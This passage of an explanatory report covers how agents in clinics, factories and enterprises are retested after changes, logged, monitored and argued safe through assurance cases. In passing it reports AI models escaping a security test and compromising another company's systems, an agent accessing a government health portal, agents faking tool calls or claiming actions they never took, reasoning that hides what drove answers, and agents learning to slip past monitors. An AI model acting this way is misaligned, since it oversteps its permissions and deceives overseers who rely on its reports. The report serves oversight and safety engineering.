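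This works best for narrow changes whose effects the manufacturer can predict and measure. When a supplier replaces an agent's general-purpose model, nobody can list every resulting change in the agent's behaviour. The hospital agent's developer could still commit in advance to a test procedure and pass marks, which is more than many suppliers now offer. The Utah pilot doesn't operate under such a plan, and an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) that the agency has not authorised any AI chatbots.

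Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a four-layer framework for agents in drug development that covers changes more broadly. A company first defines the agent's use and risk, then sets basic controls, tests the agent's behaviour over whole runs, and keeps evidence with conditions that trigger renewed validation. Higher-risk agents need deeper tests, closer monitoring and stricter triggers. Risk depends on the agent's autonomy, how well people can trace its actions, whether they can reverse them, and how the agent could affect patients.

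Two of the framework's rules are particularly useful after a change. Burugupalli and colleagues assess the basic risk before counting human review as a safeguard, so a company can't describe a dangerous agent as low-risk because somebody signs off its work. They also consider both what the agent normally does and what it could reach if a control failed. If an administrator gives the enterprise agent credentials that also open the backups, its risk rises immediately, even if it never opens the backups.

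The team drew on 113 publications and other documents, a comparison of existing standards, and interviews with 18 specialists. It then applied VITAL to four kinds of work: analysing diseases and existing treatments, choosing trial sites, rescuing trials that recruit too slowly, and weighing up trial designs. These are planning and analysis tasks, and none involves renewing a patient's prescription. Burugupalli and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether different assessors and organisations would reach the same conclusions using VITAL. Most of the team work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, a clinical-research company, so an evaluation by outsiders would be especially welcome.

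### How aviation keeps approval up to date

In aviation, an operator can lose approval for an aircraft. The aircraft needs continuing airworthiness, meaning it must still match its approved design and be safe to fly. Mechanics replace certain parts after a fixed number of flights, even if the parts look sound, and an authorised person signs the aircraft back into service after maintenance. In Europe, the certificate confirming a review of the aircraft's condition and records is normally valid for a year. When someone finds a dangerous fault in one aircraft, the authority can order every operator of that type to inspect, repair or ground theirs.

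Most of this would suit agents. Hospitals that use the same agent could learn of a fault from a single mandatory notice instead of each discovering it, and an expiry date would force someone to recheck a system that seems to be working. The comparison fails for replacement parts, because an engineer can usually tell which systems a new pump affects, while a new language model can affect any decision the agent makes. A supplier that hosts the model may also replace it without telling the hospital.

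Even in aviation, a safety analysis can fail to reflect a change. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far an automatic function could move the horizontal tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The safety analysis submitted to the regulator still contained the lower figure, as Dominic Gates reported in *The Seattle Times* in 2019. The function later contributed to two fatal crashes. Similarly, an agent's approval threshold or row limit is a single number that someone can change in a minute, though much of the safety argument may depend on it.

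### A scheme for retesting agents

A clinic could combine these practices by deciding in advance what each change requires. The table gives an example for the hospital agent.

| Change | Test before release | Where live use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in messages to patients | Saved cases, comparing old and new decisions | The current stage, if no decision gets worse |
| New drug on the list | Constructed cases for that drug, including overdue tests and interactions | Review before release, for that drug only |
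| Changed record system or laboratory tool | Contract tests, injected faults, replay of recent requests | Review of every case after release |
| New model, decision prompt or approval threshold | All saved cases, several runs each, then shadow mode | Review before release |
| Stored notes that affect decisions | The same cases with and without the notes | Review of every case after release |
| New permission or credential | Hazard analysis of everything the agent could now reach | Review before release, for actions that use it |

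Running the old and new versions on the same saved requests reduces how much a doctor has to read. If the two differ on 12 of 500 requests, the doctor can begin with those 12. Because an agent's decisions vary between runs, the clinic should also run the old version twice to see how many differences appear without any change. If the new version makes no new errors in 500 representative cases, it probably makes them in fewer than 0.6% of similar requests. The clinic has to keep adding new cases, since a developer who tunes the agent on the same 500 will eventually fit it to those cases.

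Whether a clinic can retest after every new model depends mostly on its size. At 100 renewals a day, reviewing 250 cases before release and 1,000 afterwards takes 12.5 working days. At ten renewals a day, it would take 125 working days, so if the supplier replaced the model every two months, the clinic would never finish a retest before the next model arrived. Small clinics would have to insist that the supplier keep each model version fixed for longer, or pool their results with clinics that use the same configuration.

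Evidence should also expire after a set time, because some changes go unnoticed. The clinic might require a fresh sample of reviewed cases every six months, or sooner if its logs show that the pattern of requests or decisions has drifted. The six-month interval is a judgement, and a drug that needs frequent monitoring may need a shorter one. If the date passes without a new review, the agent should automatically go back to review before release, because busy staff can easily ignore a reminder.

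One named person should be responsible for these decisions, with the authority to move the agent back a stage without asking the supplier or the finance department. That person needs a supplier contract that guarantees advance notice of changes, and a list of the current model, prompts, tools, permissions and memory settings. An urgent security repair can't wait for two weeks of shadow mode, so the responsible person can release it immediately and have a physician approve every renewal until the tests are complete.

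If moved back a stage, the factory agent would recommend gains for an engineer to enter, and the enterprise agent would make its changes on a copy of the database until somebody approved them. Restoring the previous version of the software may not be enough. If the faulty version of the hospital agent wrote "monitoring in order" in forty patients' records, the older version will read those notes too, so the clinic has to find and correct them before it resumes renewals.

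## Logs and automated monitoring

To find and correct forty faulty notes, a clinic needs a log showing what the agent did, when, and with which version of the software. Investigators can use the same log to reconstruct a run after an accident. People or software can also read the log while the agent is working and raise an alarm.

### What a record of one action should contain

The table shows how a clinic might record the renewal in the lithium case, with invented details.

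| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:32:07 UTC |
| Identity | Renewal agent, run 4471, step 4 |
| Authority | Acts for the clinic's renewal service; may renew listed drugs for up to 90 days |
| Model and prompt | Model version of 2 September 2026; renewal prompt version 31 |
| Input retrieved | Kidney test: normal, dated 11 November 2025, clinic's own laboratory; scanned letters not searched |
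| Tool call | Renew prescription: patient 20318, lithium carbonate, 400 mg at night, 90 days |
| Result returned | Accepted, order 88213 |
| Approver | None; approval rules version 12 require none |
| Effect in target system | Read back at 09:32:09: order 88213 active, sent to pharmacy |

The mistake is visible only in the input row, so a log with just the tool call and its result would look fine. The clinic can later use the version numbers to find every other renewal that the same model and prompt produced.

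The result a tool reports and the actual effect of the action need separate rows in the log, because a tool can report success when nothing has changed. For example, the simulated record system in MedAgentBench confirmed orders that it never saved. To log the effect, software has to read the record back from the target system after the action.

Published formats cover only part of this list. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes eleven mandatory fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the type of action and the outcome. The model's name and any human override are optional. To protect privacy, the log holds a hash of each tool's parameters and response instead of the text. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a small change in the data produces a completely different code. If the clinic had kept only the hash of the kidney result, it could check whether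 a copy stored elsewhere was genuine, but it couldn't tell from the hash how old the test was. Hashing also protects privacy only partly, because someone who knows the likely drugs and doses can hash each combination and look for a match.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format that keeps much more. Designed mainly for coding agents, it records prompts, reasoning, tool arguments and results, and links each session to the change it produced. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for managing such changes, and they don't report any use of the system in practice. One of their sample logs shows why it helps to record an action's effect as well as the agent's account of it. The agent reports that it has added a feature to a file, but the hash recorded after the write is that of an empty file. The hash is presumably a placeholder, since the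 sample doesn't come from a real deployment, but a reviewer who finds such a mismatch in a real log should treat it as a warning.

Companies that use several suppliers also need them to use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, is working on this. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require only the type of operation and the model's provider in every record. They require the model and the agent's identity and version when available, and leave out messages to the model unless the company chooses to include them. They don't define fields for who approved an agent call or how it affected the target system, so a hospital would have to add those itself. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the conventions were still marked "Development" in August 2026 and had no official release.

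### What older recorders do better

Aircraft, factories and drug makers have kept automatic records for decades, for different purposes.

| Recorder | Main purpose | What agent logs often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorder | Finding the cause of a crash | A required list of measurements, in a protected unit that the crew can't edit |
| Plant data historian | Troubleshooting and improving production | Continuous readings of the physical process on a common clock |
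| Pharmaceutical audit trail | Showing who changed a record | Old values that stay visible, kept as long as the record itself |

American rules require newer large airliners to record at least 88 types of measurement, including the positions of the pilots' controls and, separately, of the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. This lets investigators distinguish what a pilot commanded from what the aircraft did. Recording an agent's tool call separately from its effect makes the same distinction possible. A flight data recorder typically keeps only the last 25 hours. That is long enough for investigating a crash, which people notice immediately, but too short for investigating lithium poisoning that appears weeks after a prescription renewal.

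A plant historian is a database that stores temperatures, pressures and settings, often for years. An engineer investigating the factory agent would compare its gain changes with the historian's record of the film's tension. If the agent's clock runs two seconds fast, the oscillation may seem to start before the change that caused it. Many historians also save space by dropping readings that barely differ from the previous ones, so a small, rapid oscillation may be missing. The historian records the new gain but not why the agent chose it.

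Pharmaceutical audit trails are the closest precedent for logging the enterprise agent's actions. The American rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, require a time-stamped trail of who created, changed or deleted a record, and they forbid changes that hide the earlier entry. European manufacturing rules also require a reason for changes to important data. An administrator could not restore the old address from a log entry that reads "updated 1 row".

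### What the law and security standards require

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and who verified the result. For the hospital agent, the provider would have to decide which events are relevant.

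Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period. All three articles start to apply on the dates given earlier for high-risk systems, December 2027 and August 2028.

Six months is probably too short a time for the clinic to keep its logs. The faulty note about the lithium patient could mislead the agent at every later renewal, and staff might take a year to notice the pattern. If the clinic had kept logs only for the six-month minimum, it would no longer have the log of the run in which the agent wrote the note.

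Suppliers may claim that a log format satisfies the Act, and buyers should check such claims against the text. Sharif writes in a draft that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but the article contains no such requirement. The draft also gives the old start date of August 2026. Kainan and Hershman note that adopting their format doesn't certify compliance.

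*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the clinic, a log might show that a doctor approved a renewal at 16:52 but not what was on her screen or whether she opened the test result. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require those details, and regulators may or may not adopt the paper's interpretation. The clinic would still need those details to learn why the approval failed.

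OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, is more specific about approvals. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 testable requirements at three levels, the strictest of which is for safety-critical AI, among other uses. Kainan and Hershman quote two requirements on logging. Under one, assessors verify that logs of AI interactions include their session and AI-specific data. The other covers security-critical actions that the AI takes on its own initiative, and requires logs of the approver's identity, the time, the parameters and the decision. The standard is voluntary, and because it concerns security, meeting it wouldn't show that the hospital agent's medical decisions are sound.

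### What a hash chain can and can't prove

A log is poor evidence if someone can quietly edit it after an accident. A hash chain makes later edits visible by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Suppose a log has five entries, and someone changes the date of the kidney test in the third. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the third, fourth and fifth hashes no longer match the recorded ones. Sharif's draft uses this method, and Microsoft includes a similar log and integrity check in a tutorial for one of its agent toolkits.

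Anyone who controls the whole log can defeat the check by editing an entry and recalculating every hash after it. The clinic therefore has to store the latest hash where that person can't change it. GovTech Singapore's *Logging and Monitoring*, a set of controls for government systems, advises storing logs in a different system from the one that produced them. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a separate append-only register that issues a receipt for each signed record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed.

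A log can have a valid hash chain and still be incomplete. If the logging software never receives a tool call, it produces a valid chain without that call. The chain also stays valid if someone deletes the last ten entries, and the deletion may go unnoticed unless the final hash or an entry count is stored elsewhere. False entries get valid hashes too, such as a note reading "monitoring in order" when monitoring has failed. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about digital signatures, which prove who produced a record but not that its contents are complete or correct.

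To find missing entries, the clinic has to compare the log with another source. If the pharmacy received 100 prescriptions from the agent's account yesterday and the log contains 98, two entries are missing. This check works even if the logging software has failed, because the pharmacy counts its prescriptions independently.

Deleting personal data can also break a chain. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted content with a "tombstone" record that keeps the chain intact. The clinic would still lose evidence, so it has to decide in advance which details an investigation would need and how long it may keep them.

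### Why the target system's record is stronger evidence

An agent can report an action it didn't take. In the PhysicianBench run described earlier, for example, the model wrote a referral into its plan but never created the order. Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore want users, agents and services to keep separate records, linked by a shared identifier. A service records the request it received, whatever the agent later reports. They accept that an agent's log is useful for finding faults, but argue that an outsider can't treat it as proof. Sharif's optional signatures don't solve this problem, because they use the agent's own key.

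In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An investigator who relied only on those transcripts could have reconstructed events that never happened.

An agent's written reasoning is even weaker evidence. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better, but a clinic can't assume that the reasons in its log are the ones that determined the renewal.

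An agent's reasoning can still help reveal problems. In another 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a model to monitor a coding agent for cheating. The monitor caught 95% of instances of two common forms of cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 60% when it could see only the agent's actions and outputs. A clinic should investigate a line such as "skip the kidney check", but the absence of such a line doesn't show that the agent did the check.

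The target system's record is also incomplete. A prescribing system records that an order for lithium arrived, but not that the agent relied on an eleven-month-old test. When several organisations are involved, each may record only its own part. In an example from an August 2026 opinion article in Observer, one company's agent diagnoses, another's prescribes and a third's dispenses, but no log captures what each agent passes to the next. If the wrong drug arrives, every company can show that its own system worked. To investigate the error, the companies would need to have recorded what they sent and received at each handover.

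### Two incidents that took too long to notice or report

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). Two hours is a short time for a person to investigate a problem, but an enterprise agent that makes one change a second could make 7,200 changes in that time.

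In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. A better monitor might have shortened the delay before August, but not the one between August and September. Companies also need to decide in advance who must report an incident, to whom, and how soon.

Neither timeline shows whether the logs lacked the necessary information or whether they contained it and nobody looked. These problems need different remedies, because a company that already records the right events would gain little from recording more. The Medicare case also gives owners of government and hospital systems a reason to monitor access themselves, because the company running the agent may notice a problem late.

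### Why most alarms can be false

People can't read every entry in a large log, so companies use software to look for suspicious actions. This software may apply fixed rules, or it may be another language model that checks each action in the log.

Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 9.5 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. The share of real alarms is

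(r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f) = 9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

where r is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 42 people working eight-hour shifts, and the monitor would still miss a harmful action every two days.

Catching every harmful action would add only half a real alarm a day on average, while reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless actions.

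A monitor's false alarm rate is fairly easy to measure, because almost every alarm from an ordinary day's log will be false, but its detection rate is much harder to measure. If a company tests the monitor on 20 known harmful actions and it catches 19, the measured detection rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. The company needs to test the monitor on many more harmful actions, most of which it will have to construct.

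### Measured error rates and costs

Recent tests don't suggest that language models can meet such a strict limit by themselves. Ghafouri's results imply that her best judge of clinical runs flagged roughly 2.5% of correct runs and 83% of damaged ones. At those rates, a million runs with ten faults would produce about 25,000 false alarms and eight correct ones. Her judges were fairly small models, but the stronger ones that Sun and colleagues tested on coding sessions also missed a lot.

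Narrower monitors can raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic reported in 2025 that classifiers checking conversations for particular kinds of dangerous content increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which would still mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million requests. That rate was measured on chatbot conversations, so a hospital can't assume it would apply to prescriptions.

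Monitors that read every message are expensive to run as well. Anthropic's original classifiers added 23% to computing costs, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. A later version added only about 1%, because it runs a light check on everything and a more expensive one on the small share that looks risky. If a light check costs 0.5% of normal computing and sends 2% of the traffic to a check that costs 23%, the total is

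0.5% + 0.02 × 23% ≈ 1%

The light check has to catch the harmful cases, though, because the more expensive one never receives the rest.

Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical for a bank. Whether storage alone is impractical depends on what the bank keeps, but finding the few records that matter is the bigger expense. At 64 kilobytes per record, the maximum Sharif recommends, a million actions a day take up 64 gigabytes, or about 12 terabytes in six months. Storing that much costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Full prompts and documents could take up ten or twenty times as much space, but storing them would still cost far less than 42 reviewers.

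Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of people working in security operations centres experience burnout, that many of their alerts are false, and that they routinely miss critical ones. Alarms about an agent's decisions can take longer to judge than security alerts, since a reviewer may need medical or financial knowledge to tell a defensible decision from a bad one. As with approvals, people who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them carefully.

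### Reducing the number of alarms

A company can start with checks that don't need a model. Software can compare dates in the log and check whether an approver is missing, a model isn't on the approved list, or an agent has changed more rows than allowed. Kainan and Hershman separate these checks from questions about meaning, such as whether a code change matches a written requirement, which they leave to a language model or similar tool. Fixed rules give the same result for the same data and cost very little, but they can raise false alarms if the data are wrong.

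An invented example shows how several checks could reduce the earlier 10,000 alarms. Fixed rules first set aside 90% of the harmless actions, such as reading a public price list. A light model then reads all the remaining actions, and a stronger model reads those it flags. Each model detects 95% of the harmful actions it receives.

| Stage | Harmless actions left | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|---|
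| All actions | 999,990 | 10 |
| After fixed rules | 100,000 | 10 |
| After the light model flags 1% of harmless actions | 1,000 | 9.5 |
| After the stronger model flags 10% of harmless actions | 100 | 9 |

A reviewer now has 109 alarms to read, which takes less than four hours. About one in twelve is real. The stronger model has a higher false alarm rate because the harmless actions it receives already look suspicious.

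The example is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the rules never set aside a harmful action, although a harmless-looking read could be the first step in exposing data. It also assumes that the stronger model catches 95% of the harmful actions it receives. The two models may overlook the same mistakes if they come from the same supplier, as may a monitor and the agent it checks. An agent may also learn to act in ways that its monitor doesn't flag.

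Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. They compare companies that choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors. An agent that summarises meetings needs much less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. How quickly someone reviews an alarm from a single agent should also depend on the risk. A clinic might have a pharmacist review a doubtful lithium renewal within minutes, while a spelling mistake in a message to a patient can wait until the end of the week.

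They also suggest sampling, as network engineers do when they record one data packet in a thousand. Like the clinic's sample of renewals, this can reveal a common problem but will probably miss a rare one. A one-in-a-thousand sample of the million actions above has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten harmful ones. Sampling what people review is much safer than sampling what the software records. A clinic that logged only one renewal in a thousand would almost certainly have no record of the lithium case, so it should log every action that changes something and have people review a sample of only the routine entries.

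Some critics argue that companies should limit what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits work only for failures that somebody predicted, and that monitoring is needed for the rest. They are partly right, because a monitoring model may detect a strange sequence of actions that no rule describes. But for actions that nobody can undo, the company still needs a limit, or a monitor that delays each action until the check is complete.

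A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, so staff can easily assume that nothing is wrong. Kainan and Hershman describe a similar problem on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. GitHub accepts a change if a required check is marked "skipped", so they insist that the check fail when the agent's record is missing. A clinic could test its monitor every hour by sending it a made-up prescription renewal for a patient whose kidney test is overdue, and have separate software call someone if no alarm follows.

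## Assurance cases that combine the evidence

Tests, enforced limits, human reviewers and logs each support a different claim about an agent, and none is enough on its own to decide whether a clinic should use it. An assurance case combines them into a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting. Readers can then see which evidence supports each claim and object to a particular step.

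### Where assurance cases come from

Assurance cases grew out of British safety regulation, largely in response to accidents. Britain began licensing nuclear plants after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale and required operators to justify the safety of their plants to an inspectorate. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Similar rules for railways followed in 1994, and the Ministry of Defence added the requirement to its standards for equipment and software during the 1990s.

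Before safety cases, offshore operators followed detailed government rules, and inspectors checked whether they complied. A safety case requires the operator to explain why its own platform is safe, including from hazards that no rule mentions. This suits AI agents, for which few detailed rules exist yet. But safety cases can be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the one for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

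### The parts of a case

A case starts with a top claim about the whole system. As context, the writer states where and when the claim applies, which version of the system it covers, and what words such as "acceptably" mean. The writer then divides the top claim into sub-claims, and keeps dividing until each is narrow enough for a test result or other evidence to support it directly. At every level, the writer gives an argument for why the claim should be true if the statements below it are.

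A defeater is a reason why part of the case might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a wrong renewal in last month's records. An undercutting defeater removes a reason to believe a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the clinic might discover that the software judging its tests looked up laboratory results with the same incomplete query as the agent.

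Most people who draw assurance cases use goal structuring notation. Each claim, or "goal", goes in a rectangle, and the reasoning that divides a claim into sub-claims goes in a parallelogram. Evidence, called a "solution", goes in a circle. Arrows with solid heads lead from each claim down to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context and assumptions. A small hollow diamond under a claim means its support is unfinished. An extension to the notation lets reviewers attach defeaters and mark the parts they defeat.

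A diagram for the prescription agent would have the main claim in a rectangle at the top, with the context beside it. A parallelogram below would explain how the claim is divided into five sub-claims, each in its own rectangle with its evidence in circles underneath. If nobody had yet measured how many errors the physicians catch, the rectangle for that sub-claim would be marked with a hollow diamond, and the medical director would know that the case was incomplete.

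### A small case for the prescription agent

The details of this case are invented. The case covers the agent's renewals of lisinopril at an unchanged dose, for up to 90 days, for adults under 75 who have taken it for at least a year. Its top claim is that no more than 1 in 200 of these renewals will be wrong from 1 February to 31 July 2027. Lisinopril lowers blood pressure but can raise potassium and affect the kidneys, so patients need blood tests.

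The context defines a wrong renewal as one that an independent physician with the patient's full medical history would have refused. It also lists the versions of the model, prompt and tools, and states that the medical director chose the limit of 1 in 200. That limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, so no test could have determined it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Inference | Doubt that remains |
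|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly renews at most 0.5% of requests | One error in 1,250 randomly chosen old requests, so an upper limit of 0.38% | Next year's requests will resemble the old ones | The old records may lack facts that would have changed the decision |
| Software blocks other drugs, changed doses and overdue tests | 500 forbidden requests, all blocked | Every renewal passes through this software | The software may read an incomplete record |
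| Physicians catch many of the remaining errors | 30 of 50 planted errors caught before release | They will catch real errors about as often | Real errors may be harder to see |
| The clinic can find and correct wrong renewals | Nightly comparison of the log with the pharmacy's orders, and a practice recall | A complete log lets staff trace every affected patient | Somebody has to notice the first error |
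| The evidence still applies to the agent in use | A contract that fixes the model version, and rules for retesting | The clinic will detect any change that matters | Patients or medical advice may change while the software stays the same |

The step from the five sub-claims to the top claim needs its own argument. The top claim relies on the first result, that at most 0.38% of renewals are wrong, and treats physician review as extra protection. Combining this with the third result, that physicians catch 60% of the errors, would suggest that only about 0.15% of renewals reach patients with an error. The top claim does not use this lower figure because the physicians read the same record as the agent, so they may catch hardly any errors caused by a missing laboratory result.

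Suppose a nurse raises the defeater that some patients have their blood tested elsewhere, as in the lithium case. The clinic contacts other laboratories about a sample of 200 patients and finds newer results for six of them (3%). If one in ten such results should have stopped a renewal, about 0.3% of all renewals would be wrong in a way the replay couldn't detect. Adding this to 0.38% gives 0.68%, above the 0.5% limit. The arithmetic is rough, but the top claim no longer has enough support.

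The clinic could connect the other laboratories' results to its record system, replay the requests and revise the case. It could instead exclude patients who have had tests elsewhere, if it can reliably identify them.

### Where agents weaken the argument

The replay in this example was accurate and the top claim was clear, but the step between them was faulty. In their study of military command and control, Richard and colleagues conclude that this is a general problem with agents, which weaken the argument connecting evidence to claims more than they weaken the evidence or the claims themselves.

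They reason that testers examine a particular system under particular conditions, at selected points and with selected measures. The results support a claim about the system in service only if all four match real use. The eight testing assumptions described earlier provide that match for ordinary software, but agents weaken all eight. A supplier can therefore complete every required test and still have little basis for predicting how its agent will behave in service.

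Combining systems can also invalidate the argument. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the 43% doesn't measure how often ordinary combinations fail. But the experiment shows that a hospital can't conclude from separate test results that two agents are safe together.

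### Four narrower claims

Richard and colleagues found no support in public documents for broad claims about how a whole agent system behaves. They think testers can support narrower claims if the necessary methods mature.

A claim can cover a bounded mission envelope, meaning a particular role under stated conditions. The lisinopril claim does this by naming the drug, dose, patients and dates. These limits help only if software or staff can tell when a request falls outside them, which is easier with "adults under 75" than with "patients with no complications".

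Testers can judge the correctness of an agent's run instead of its final answer, using rules like the earlier one that requires a recent kidney result before a renewal. Software can apply the same rule after the model changes, but reviewing steps by hand is slow and expensive. Richard and colleagues don't think anyone can yet fully specify what makes open-ended reasoning correct.

Executable constraints support a claim that software will stop certain actions. One proposed design formally verifies a policy before release and then compares each action with it, so most of the work happens outside the live system. Another proposal, the behavioural contract, guarantees only that the agent will meet a condition with at least a stated probability. A clinic would need to know which guarantee it had. Neither approach can express a broad instruction such as "look after this patient" as a property that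 software can prove.

Finally, testers can measure how much results normally vary between runs by repeating a task with the same model, tools, settings and starting memory. These results serve as a baseline. If decisions usually differ between runs in one to three of 100 saved cases, a difference in nine would call for an investigation. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss slow deterioration, because each small change becomes part of the baseline. To address this, Richard and colleagues describe running a frozen copy of the approved system on a sample of live requests for comparison.

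After noticing a change, the clinic has to find out whether a stored note, a tool or something else caused it, and then correct every record the fault affected. Replaying a saved run with one note removed can help locate the cause, but only if the software recorded where each note came from. Richard and colleagues say such recording is rare.

### What remains for governance

Testing can't answer some questions before release, and Richard and colleagues leave these to governance. Evidence needs an expiry condition, and a named owner has to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. Adding an agent to a group should reopen the assurance case for the whole group, even if the new agent has passed its own tests. The owner therefore has to keep deciding whether to use the system.

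Nobody has established how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest or a shutdown. The biggest gap is human supervision, which Richard and colleagues identify as a weakened assumption but mostly leave out of their assessment of solutions. The four narrower claims do little to support a hospital's assurance case if that case depends on a pharmacist paying attention.

The study is a good guide to what an assurance case must cover, but it is weaker evidence of how badly existing cases would fail. It draws on documents and a dozen interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with people the researchers chose through personal contacts. They ran no experiment, and many of the methods they recommend have been described only in preprints. In an experiment, researchers could put several agents with apparently sound cases into service and compare how often each type of claim turned out to be false.

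### A method for building AI safety cases

Safety cases in aerospace, rail and nuclear power usually start from a design specification and a list of ways known parts can fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) adapts the method to systems whose abilities developers discover after training. It classifies claims, arguments and evidence, and provides templates for arranging them into a case and patterns for recurring problems.

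Their five types of argument are demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative. The comparative type is especially relevant to the prescription agent. If physicians often disagree about renewals, the clinic may have no agreed right answer to test against, but it can compare the agent's errors with those in ordinary care. This argument supports only the claim that the agent is no worse than current practice. The case must also show that current practice is acceptable, which nobody may ever have examined.

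Other patterns cover model updates, new abilities that appear during evaluation, and decisions based on a risk threshold. Lee and colleagues want software to link claims to live measurements, so that a case changes when the evidence changes. They also propose a validator that regulators or accredited outsiders would use to check cases, and a shared registry of approved cases.

The method's worked example is an AI system that evaluates government tenders. One example can show that people are able to use the method, but not that the resulting cases lead to better decisions. The possible harms, such as a wrongly rejected tender, are also very different from those in a hospital, such as a wrong prescription.

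### When the evidence itself is wrong

Sometimes the evidence fails before the argument, which Richard and colleagues see as the weak link. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (October 2026), Ferris and Bonilla followed a healthcare practice's software platform for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. Coding agents had written it for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. She couldn't check the code line by line, so she relied on tests, monitors and separate reviewing agents.

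Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 20 of 200 checks stop running and 176 of the other 180 pass, this method gives a pass rate of 97.8%, although only 88% of the intended checks have passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

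The reviewing agents had no access to the development conversation, which gave them some independence. But they came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they could have missed the same kinds of errors. The operator sometimes also asked models from several suppliers difficult questions, without showing any model the others' answers.

Some of her checks worked well. She had agents recreate known failures to confirm that the tests would detect them. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with 84 items from security guidance and American health-privacy rules, and found that the checks covered 69 of them (82.1%). This coverage doesn't show whether the platform was secure.

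The study covers one operator and one platform, using two interviews and six months of project records. It can't show how common these failures are, or whether her methods reduced the number of defects. But it does provide a good reason to add further sub-claims under every test result in an assurance case, stating that the check ran, that it measured the intended outcome, and that no missing results were left out of the total. For the enterprise agent, successfully restoring a backup in a practice run would be much better evidence than a "backup complete" message.

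### The Nimrod review and its criticism

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they can become paperwork that confirms a decision already taken. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before the fire.

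Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. About 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% unclassified when BAE Systems presented its work as finished. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

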